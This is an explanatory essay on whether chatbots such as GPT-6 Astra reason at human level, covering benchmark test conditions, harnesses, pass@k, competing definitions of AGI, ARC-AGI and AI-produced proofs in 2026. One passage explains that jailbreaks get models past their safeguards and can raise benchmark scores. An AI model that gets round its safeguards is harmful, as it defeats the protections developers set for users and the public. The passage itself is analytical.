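# Whether chatbots reason at human level, and how tools and jailbreaks change the answer

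## What a test score measures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. Developers and outside researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. As models began to score near the maximum on the easier benchmarks, researchers wrote harder ones, and some now consist of problems that only specialists can solve. When a model outscores experts on such a test, people may conclude that it reasons at human level.

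OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, meaning roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), called the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to have problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Whether high scores are evidence of AGI depends on what the tests measure.

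### The conditions behind a score

A chatbot is built around a model, a mathematical function that takes in a string of text fragments and gives a probability for each possible next one. To test the model, someone has to word the question, decide how much the model may write before it answers and how many times it may try, and connect it to anything else the task requires. A score therefore measures the model under particular test conditions, and the same model can get different scores on the same test if those conditions change.

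The prompt, the text that carries the question and the instructions, is the simplest of these conditions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs that researchers use to run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. All four word the prompt differently, and they also differ in how much randomness they allow in the model's choice of words. These differences matter little on this test. One OpenAI model averaged between 74% and 80% across the settings, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions.

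Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how many intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. The setting can fail without anyone noticing. Epoch AI found that one cloud provider never received it, so a model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who had tested only there might have concluded that extra reasoning did not help the model.

Test conditions affect a score more when a model has to act as well as answer. The model then needs a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The harness may also let it use outside tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs from real software projects, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model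 Kimi K2 Thinking. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another (Constantin, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026).

A model's score can also depend on the computer it works on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes running one of its models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with the same harness and tasks but six different allowances of computing resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest. Raising the allowance to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Above that level, the model began to succeed with methods that tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. One task could be solved with either a large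 software toolkit or a few lines of mathematics written from scratch, and under a tight limit only models that defaulted to writing the mathematics had a chance of solving it. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

Test conditions often differ, even within one company. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, describes how Anthropic tested successive Claude models on SWE-bench Verified. For Claude 4, it removed a planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five trials at maximum effort. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. Differences between these scores therefore reflect changes in the test as well as progress in the models.

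A test score can also depend on safeguards, which restrict what a model will answer. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons, and add separate filters that block dangerous answers. The default release, the version that ordinary users get, has these safeguards on. Developers also test models with some of them off. OpenAI's announcement, for example, includes a result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards". A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have made it refuse. If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, a jailbreak can raise the score without adding to what the model knows, though it may also make the resulting answers worse.

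### Capability and performance

Cognitive scientists have long separated what a person can do from what the person did on a given day. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky called these competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms without assuming anything about machine minds. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For AI models the usual word is capability, and the conditions need only be achievable, so a model has a capability if somebody could actually set things up so that it does the task. Elicitation means finding that setup, through better prompts, more thinking time, tools or further training.

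Performance on a test can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that neither passing nor failing a single test establishes whether a language model has a capacity.

Still, it is easier to rule out that a test overstates a model's ability than that it understates it. A model that succeeds without the ability being tested may have guessed luckily, seen the answers beforehand (researchers call this contamination), or found a shortcut that happens to work on these questions. An evaluator can check for these by repeating the test, writing new questions and varying the old ones. If the model still succeeds, it has the ability, because the other explanations have been ruled out. A failure is harder to interpret because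 another prompt, another tool or another hour of thinking might have led to success, and nobody can try every possibility.

In a study of grammar, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where a verb must agree with a distant noun. Andrew Lampinen later noted that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. This difference in testing caused most of the gap. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced.

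Researchers still dispute other cases. Webb and colleagues reported that models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, found that performance fell, and concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which models of that time did badly without a tool to run code, so on this reading the puzzle measured counting. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap, and note that people must also keep count but find it less of a hindrance, especially when they can look back at the scrambled alphabet.

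A model's score also depends on whether it can work through a problem before answering. Models that fail when they must answer immediately often succeed when they can write out their steps, just as a student who can't do a sum in their head may solve it with pencil and paper. Failing to answer correctly right away therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

One might object that if any failure can be blamed on the test conditions, no evidence could ever show that a model lacks an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) partly answers this objection by saying that a system has a capability when it would *reliably* succeed if it "tried". By this definition, one lucky success in unusual conditions is not enough to show an ability, while repeated failure under many good setups is evidence against one, though not conclusive. A model that refuses to answer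 has not tried, so its refusal is no evidence about what it can do.

### One success in ten tries

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 30% of tries. The chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the model solves the problem at least once about 97% of the time. In general, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Researchers average this probability over all the problems in a test and call the result pass@k.

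The rise from 30% to 97% applies to a single problem, not to a test on which a model scores 30%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models that both score 50%. One has an even chance of solving each problem, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. After ten tries at each problem, the first has solved nearly all of them at least once, and the second is still at 50%. Which model is better depends on the use. The paper proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves on at least a given fraction of its tries. On mathematics problems of a kind missing from the training it studied, a small model solved about 15% of problems on at least one in five tries, but only 1% on at least four in five.

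Allowing many tries also rewards guessing. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries, almost as high as the chance for the model with real but unreliable skill. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its comparisons of repeated attempts.

A right answer among ten attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one model solved 15.9% of software repair problems with one try and 56% with 250 tries, on tasks where a project's own tests can check each attempt. Competition mathematics had no automatic checker. A small model's chance of producing at least one right answer there rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.44% with 10,000, but the best of several selection methods,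 which included taking the most common answer, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same bottleneck. Going from 8 to 16 tries raised the share of hard problems with at least one right answer from 60.32% to 68.93%, while the accuracy of the selected answer stayed near 38%.

A pass@k score is only a limited measure of what a model can do alone. If a checker can pick out the correct attempts, the score measures what the model and the checker can do together. Without a checker, it is an upper limit on how well the model could do by choosing among its own attempts. Mathematicians also make many failed attempts, but recognizing the one that works is part of their skill.

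### What "human-level" can mean

The human standard is just as imprecise. "Human-level" can mean the level of a typical adult, a trained expert, the best expert alive, or a team of experts. The gap between a typical adult and a team of experts is enormous, and a model can meet one standard long before it meets the next.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to put such scores on a scale. It grades systems' performance using percentiles of human ability as thresholds.

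| Level | Performance on a task | Example in a narrow field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo |
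| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | The chess program Stockfish |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so "Competent" is a higher standard than it sounds. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with the Competent level. But the median chemist knows much more organic chemistry than the median adult, who knows almost none. The same report reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

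Morris and colleagues also separated depth from breadth. A system earns a general rating only if it reaches the threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 they judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, and therefore Emerging overall. Under this scheme, a superb result in mathematics earns a high rating for mathematics, but the claim that a system "reasons at human level" needs evidence from many other fields. They did not specify how many. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaced the division into narrow and general with graded levels of breadth, which suits models whose abilities are wide but uneven.

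The scale rates what a system can do, and its authors warned that the system may perform worse in use. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best work. The scale also doesn't supply human scores to compare with the machine's, so researchers must still find people and test them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on the levels, says existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with people.

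People who agree on the scores can still interpret them in at least three ways. Some hold that a model that matches experts across many hard tests has human-level ability, however it works internally. Others hold that human-level ability means learning new tasks unaided, so a score reached with help built for the test does not show it. Many who work on safety want to measure the most that anyone could get a model to do with good tools, long thinking and no safeguards, because a determined misuser might get that far.

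## The case that expert-level scores show human-level ability

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, reporters asked whether the model marked the arrival of AGI. Greg Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contracts and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026). The company defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

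Brockman stated a conclusion more than he argued for it. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in *Nature* seven months earlier, argues the case in detail. Four academics at the University of California San Diego wrote it: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say such a system needs breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real strength within them, but need not be perfect, master every field, work as a brain works or outdo humanity. Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, that "insofar as individual humans possess general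 intelligence, current LLMs do too."

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at mathematical olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. In February 2026, they argued that the leading models had reached the first two tiers.

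### The argument from performance

The method goes back to Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass as human in a conversation by text. Other researchers at San Diego ran a version of the game and found in March 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. That result is weaker than it sounds, since much cruder programs have fooled judges with conversational tricks. What Chen and colleagues keep from Turing is the principle that one should judge a mind by what it does. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

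1. We credit people with an ability on the strength of what they do.
2. Leading models do as well as experts, or better, on hard problems.
3. We ask no further test of people.
4. Unless we hold machines to a different standard, we should therefore credit the models with the ability too.

On the third premise, the *Nature* article observes that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We gather evidence by talking to them and watching them solve problems. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the further claim that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

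Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has a related complaint about changing standards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Now that AI has done so, he objects to a "neverending shell game" in which doubters name a new feat as soon as a machine has performed the last one.

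The complaint is fair when made against anyone who said that a particular feat would settle the matter. But people can also discover that a feat required less than they had supposed. Arithmetic is one example, since a pocket calculator beats any human at it, yet everyone in the debate, including Chen and colleagues, agrees that the calculator lacks general intelligence. Chen and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on breadth of ability, which Morris and colleagues also required for a general rating.

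### Whether the process matters

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment at Daily Nous, rejected the principle itself. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any test conducted by keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin also denied that treating people differently from machines is mere bias. When a person gives a good answer, we already know that a human brain produced it, and we have some idea from our own case of what that involves. Similarly, a shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should look harder after learning that skilled people have been making imitation apples.

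Alfredo Vannacci makes a similar point in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a reply published in *Nature*. Vannacci argues that we have no explanation for human behaviour that competes with intelligence, but we do have one for a language model's output. Engineers built the model to predict the next fragment of text, and that mechanism is enough to explain what it produces. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for.

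Nothing could meet this standard. If neuroscientists explained everything a person does by the firing of cells, people would still be intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also explains very little about how it reached a particular proof, just as knowing that neurons fire explains little about how a mathematician reached one. Bergen said of the whole field that "we do not understand why we were successful".

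Maudlin's example is harder to answer. It shows that good output does not logically guarantee intelligence, and defenders of the argument should concede this. They can still infer ability from behaviour as the best explanation, as Maudlin does, but they must then ask whether something like a look-up table explains the models' output well. It might for questions with published answers, but a table could contain the answer to a problem nobody had solved only if whoever filled it in had solved the problem first.

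Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote a second published reply and gave a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They point out that psychologists learned long ago not to infer a capacity directly from behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, yet few would credit the birds with abstract reasoning. The reply also cites a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

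That finding is more useful than the pigeon example because it identifies a difference in behaviour. A test that scored only the final ratings would miss this difference, but adding doubtful cases and scoring confidence would reveal it. The finding is therefore at least as good a reason to improve performance tests as to stop treating performance as evidence.

### Memorisation and new mathematics

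The second premise fails if models only appear to solve hard problems. Models train on a large share of what people have published, so a correct answer may be memorized. Critics call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for systems that recombine their training text without understanding it. For example, in October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts.

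Memorization can't explain a model's success on a problem that no one had solved before. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model and noted that it used ideas from a distant field. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes a statement in which OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics.

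Critics can still make the weaker claim that models recombine known techniques. Quattrociocchi and colleagues said this of early AI solutions to Erdős problems, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, and added that some of those problems had stayed open only because few people had looked at them. They wrote before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems proved conjectures that specialists had spent whole careers on.

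The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems such as dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the halves. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist. The conjecture implies that for many such problems even a slight improvement on a standard approximation is NP-hard. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, among 372 results from an internal model that the public could not use. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), the company said that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, so people seem to have contributed little beyond the questions. The work was also quick. OpenAI began training the model on August 28, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the paper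 is dated September 23.

Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, has certified the proof. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody had yet understood more than a few of the results. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years, but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also reported that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers in the field had been using. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that chatbots only recombine existing ideas, unless most human mathematics also counts as recombination.

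The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials of degree *d* that take bits as inputs and give values between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if the value varies by more than a negligible amount, at least one bit has an influence on it of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*. This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm outputs yes after reading its input *T* times is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can keep reading influential bits until the probability hardly varies, so quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads.

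Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026, with an influence of about 1/*d*⁶. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that PSI used its own research system to run instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想* that the system found a complete proof on the third day of its run and later improved the result twice. AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof. David Turturean, who built the system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. Lean accepted the proof, and experts at MIT and Stanford have understood it and written their own exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he thinks people would very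 likely have proved it too, given some more years, and that he does not know how much PSI's harness contributed.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the count of prime numbers up to *n* stays within roughly √*n* of a standard estimate. In August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude attempted it and failed but made progress on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) credits "Anthropic models" without specifying which ones or whether the public could use them. The human contribution was larger than in the other two cases. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls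 starting the search in an easier setting and then steering it towards one that might let him combine two ideas, and says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof. No readable version exists. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can be sure that the hypothesis is true but know little about why, and they may take years to judge how original the ideas are.

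Companies choose which results to announce, which limits what one can infer from them. When OpenAI published ten earlier results from Astra, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Without a count of failures, nobody can calculate a success rate. But nobody proves the Riemann hypothesis by a lucky guess, so even one success is strong evidence of capability, though it is little evidence of reliability. The successes also come from more than one company. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs establish different bounds.

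Memorisation therefore cannot explain the best results in mathematics, where models have also reached the highest tier that Chen and colleagues described. In February, Chen and colleagues did not claim that any model had reached that tier.

### Uneven ability

Mathematics is only one field, and an unusually favourable one, because a program can check the answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe current models as brittle, sensitive to how a question is worded and inconsistent outside curated tests. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by weakening the term. (Some critics would measure how efficiently a system learns instead.)

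The standard reply is that people's abilities are uneven too. No one can do every cognitive task, and an excellent mathematician may be bad at cooking or small talk. Models confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories and cognitive biases, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compared the models' weaknesses to neurological deficits. A person who can no longer form lasting memories may still be generally intelligent.

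This reply works against anyone who demands perfection, but less well against the philosopher Elisa Freschi's objection, in the same discussion, that models make a completely different type of mistake from humans. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can usually say where their own knowledge is weak, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict.

A model's pattern of errors matters because we use test scores to infer what else people can do. An examiner who sets a few hard calculus problems can assume that a student who solves them can also do fractions, since human abilities tend to occur in familiar combinations. A model's abilities may combine differently, and some models that solve very hard problems still fail at things most people find easy. The same score then supports a narrower conclusion about the model than about the student. So the third premise is not quite right.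 We ask no further test of people partly because we already know a great deal about what else a person with that score can do. Evaluators can make up for knowing less about models, but only by testing them more widely.

It is also unclear which tasks should count. The *Nature* article answers critics who think intelligence requires a body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, found this puzzling because the article defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then treats including tasks that involve movement as bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post responding to the article, concludes that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the title's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. This is a serious problem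 for the claim that AGI has arrived, but not much of a problem for claims about reasoning in a particular field, because researchers can specify the field and test for it.

### When many agents do the work

Under the argument from performance, the ability belongs to whatever did the work, which may not be a chatbot. Suppose a company sets hundreds of copies of a model to work on a problem, with software to divide the labour, pass messages and discard failed attempts. If they prove a theorem, the argument shows that the whole system can prove it, but not that one copy could have done so alone. The natural human comparison is a research group, and we do not automatically credit each member of a group with being able to prove its theorems alone.

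Defenders can answer that every mathematical idea in such a system still comes from some copy of the model, just as every idea in a research group comes from one of its members. That is a good argument that the models reason, but measuring how well a single copy reasons without the others requires a separate test.

The three proofs differ in how directly they bear on chatbots. If the Unique Games proof came from one agent and one prompt, as most of OpenAI's results did, it is evidence about something fairly close to a chatbot, though not one available to subscribers at the time. PSI's result came from a research system, and nobody outside the company has compared the contributions of its parts. Alpöge helped choose where to look in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is evidence of what a mathematician and Claude can do together, and only indirectly of what Claude could do alone.

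## The case that human-level ability means learning new tasks unaided

Chen and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet would also consider how much preparation it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can "buy" almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two chess players have the same rating, one after 500 games and the other after five million. The first learned far more from each game and would probably learn an unfamiliar game sooner.

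The foundation that Chollet co-founded to run tests based on this idea gives his definition in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. A system's intelligence is the efficiency with which it acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system knew about a task beforehand, and experience is the new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is, roughly, how far the task differs from anything it has met. If one leaves out the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks, each task contributes something like

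generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

so a system scores highest when it masters a very unfamiliar task from little knowledge and little practice. The full version measures all of these with algorithmic information theory, in which the information in something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate a chatbot's intelligence from the formula.

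Chollet designed a set of puzzles as a practical substitute. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", which people have at birth or acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist. ARC Prize leaves out written English, for example, because it would put people who don't know the language and machines that haven't trained on it at a disadvantage.

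*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its later puzzle games, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The foundation rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. A company could in principle meet that definition by training a system for one job after another, and the system might still be unable to do a job it hadn't been prepared for.

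*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An elderly judge may be slow to learn new software but still reason superbly about the law, and someone who wants a legal opinion needs that skill, however long it took to acquire.

### Separating the model from its designers

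If a company prepares a model for a particular test, it deserves part of the credit for the score. People can write strategies for the test into the harness, or train the model on similar tasks. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, the training needs little human labour. A model can generate new tasks of the same kind, solve them, and train on the reasoning that worked, provided a program can check the answers. After millions of such tasks, the real test may contain little that is new to the model.

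The foundation suspects that this happened with its own earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt did not name the test or explain that the numbers in the grids stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the puzzles' colour code. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on material about the puzzles, but much weaker evidence that Google had targeted them, since the public puzzles and discussions of them are widely available online. The paper says the exposure may have been incidental.

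Every model owes its abilities to human designers in some sense, but the foundation objects to preparation that raises the score on its test without improving performance in any other field. It wants to test models as it would test a person who arrives knowing nothing about the games. Abilities gained from general training then count as the model's own, much as what a person learned at school counts as theirs.

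The paper also argues that current models, unlike humans, reason well only in fields where they have absorbed enough knowledge and a program can check answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proofs of autumn 2026 do not refute the claim. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, though OpenAI's account of its October results suggests those strategies could be minimal.

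The foundation had expected machines to need more actions than people to learn an unfamiliar game. But with the harness that suited it best, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* still does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

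This may look like the "shell game" that Aaronson complained about, but the foundation warned when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. However, its definition of AGI covers *any* skill a human can acquire, so no finite set of games can prove that a model meets it. Each success on unfamiliar tasks makes it more likely that a model can learn generally, and enough successes should convince a reasonable person, though the foundation has not said what would be enough.

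### Equal scores with different causes

A person and a machine may get the same score for different underlying reasons, as critics of accuracy benchmarks have often pointed out. Psychologists have long faced this problem in comparing adults with infants and other animals, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied their methods to machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that models have often passed tests by using statistical shortcuts. A student can do the same by noticing that the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually right. That student's score would collapse if the examiner made all the options equally long, while a student who knew the subject would do as well as before.

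Most of Firestone's article warns against the opposite mistake, inferring a difference in ability from a difference in behaviour. Infants drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about gravity. But they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, so they apparently expect things to fall but have poor motor control. Image-recognition programs labelled a pattern of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle", which seemed bizarre, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When experimenters similarly restricted people's choices, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

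Some differences survive a fairer test. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language so that his vocal tract would not hold him back, but he never mastered the grammar. Nine image-recognition networks did no better than chance, or barely better, at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone concluded that the testing conditions could not explain this failure. (These were image classifiers from before 2020, so the result says nothing directly about today's chatbots.)

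Firestone's method can therefore support either side. An examiner who makes allowances for a machine's failures should look equally hard for shortcuts behind its successes. This is another reason to use unfamiliar tasks, because shortcuts learned from old questions are less likely to work on them.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support conclusions about the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. They used keyword search and automatic screening to narrow down 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. From the remaining papers, 29 experts selected and examined 445 that introduced benchmarks.

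About 78% of the papers defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 32.4% compared the models with people. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

The choice of questions was another weakness. In 12.3% of cases the researchers relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain, and in another 27% they relied on it partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Repeating the test would not reveal this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave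 out much of the ability in question.

The review supports caution about benchmarks more than it supports Chollet's view of intelligence. A badly designed test can also underestimate a model, and 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in special formats that may themselves be difficult for models. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the later tests on which OpenAI based its claims for Astra.

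### The reaction to Astra

Specialists raised similar doubts after Brockman's announcement. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said that ARC-AGI-3 measures efficient adaptation and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), which are only part of human intelligence. He thought there would probably never be a single test for all of it. His objection applies equally to Chollet's definition and Brockman's claim.

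Walsh also confidently predicted that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". If Astra failed such a task, researchers would still have to rule out that the failure came from how they presented the task, as in Firestone's examples.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, raised a more basic objection. Johnson asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", at what tasks, and with which tools. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by economically valuable work, but what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Johnson concluded that no definition or measure is stable enough to show that Astra is AGI, which would also mean that nobody could show it isn't.

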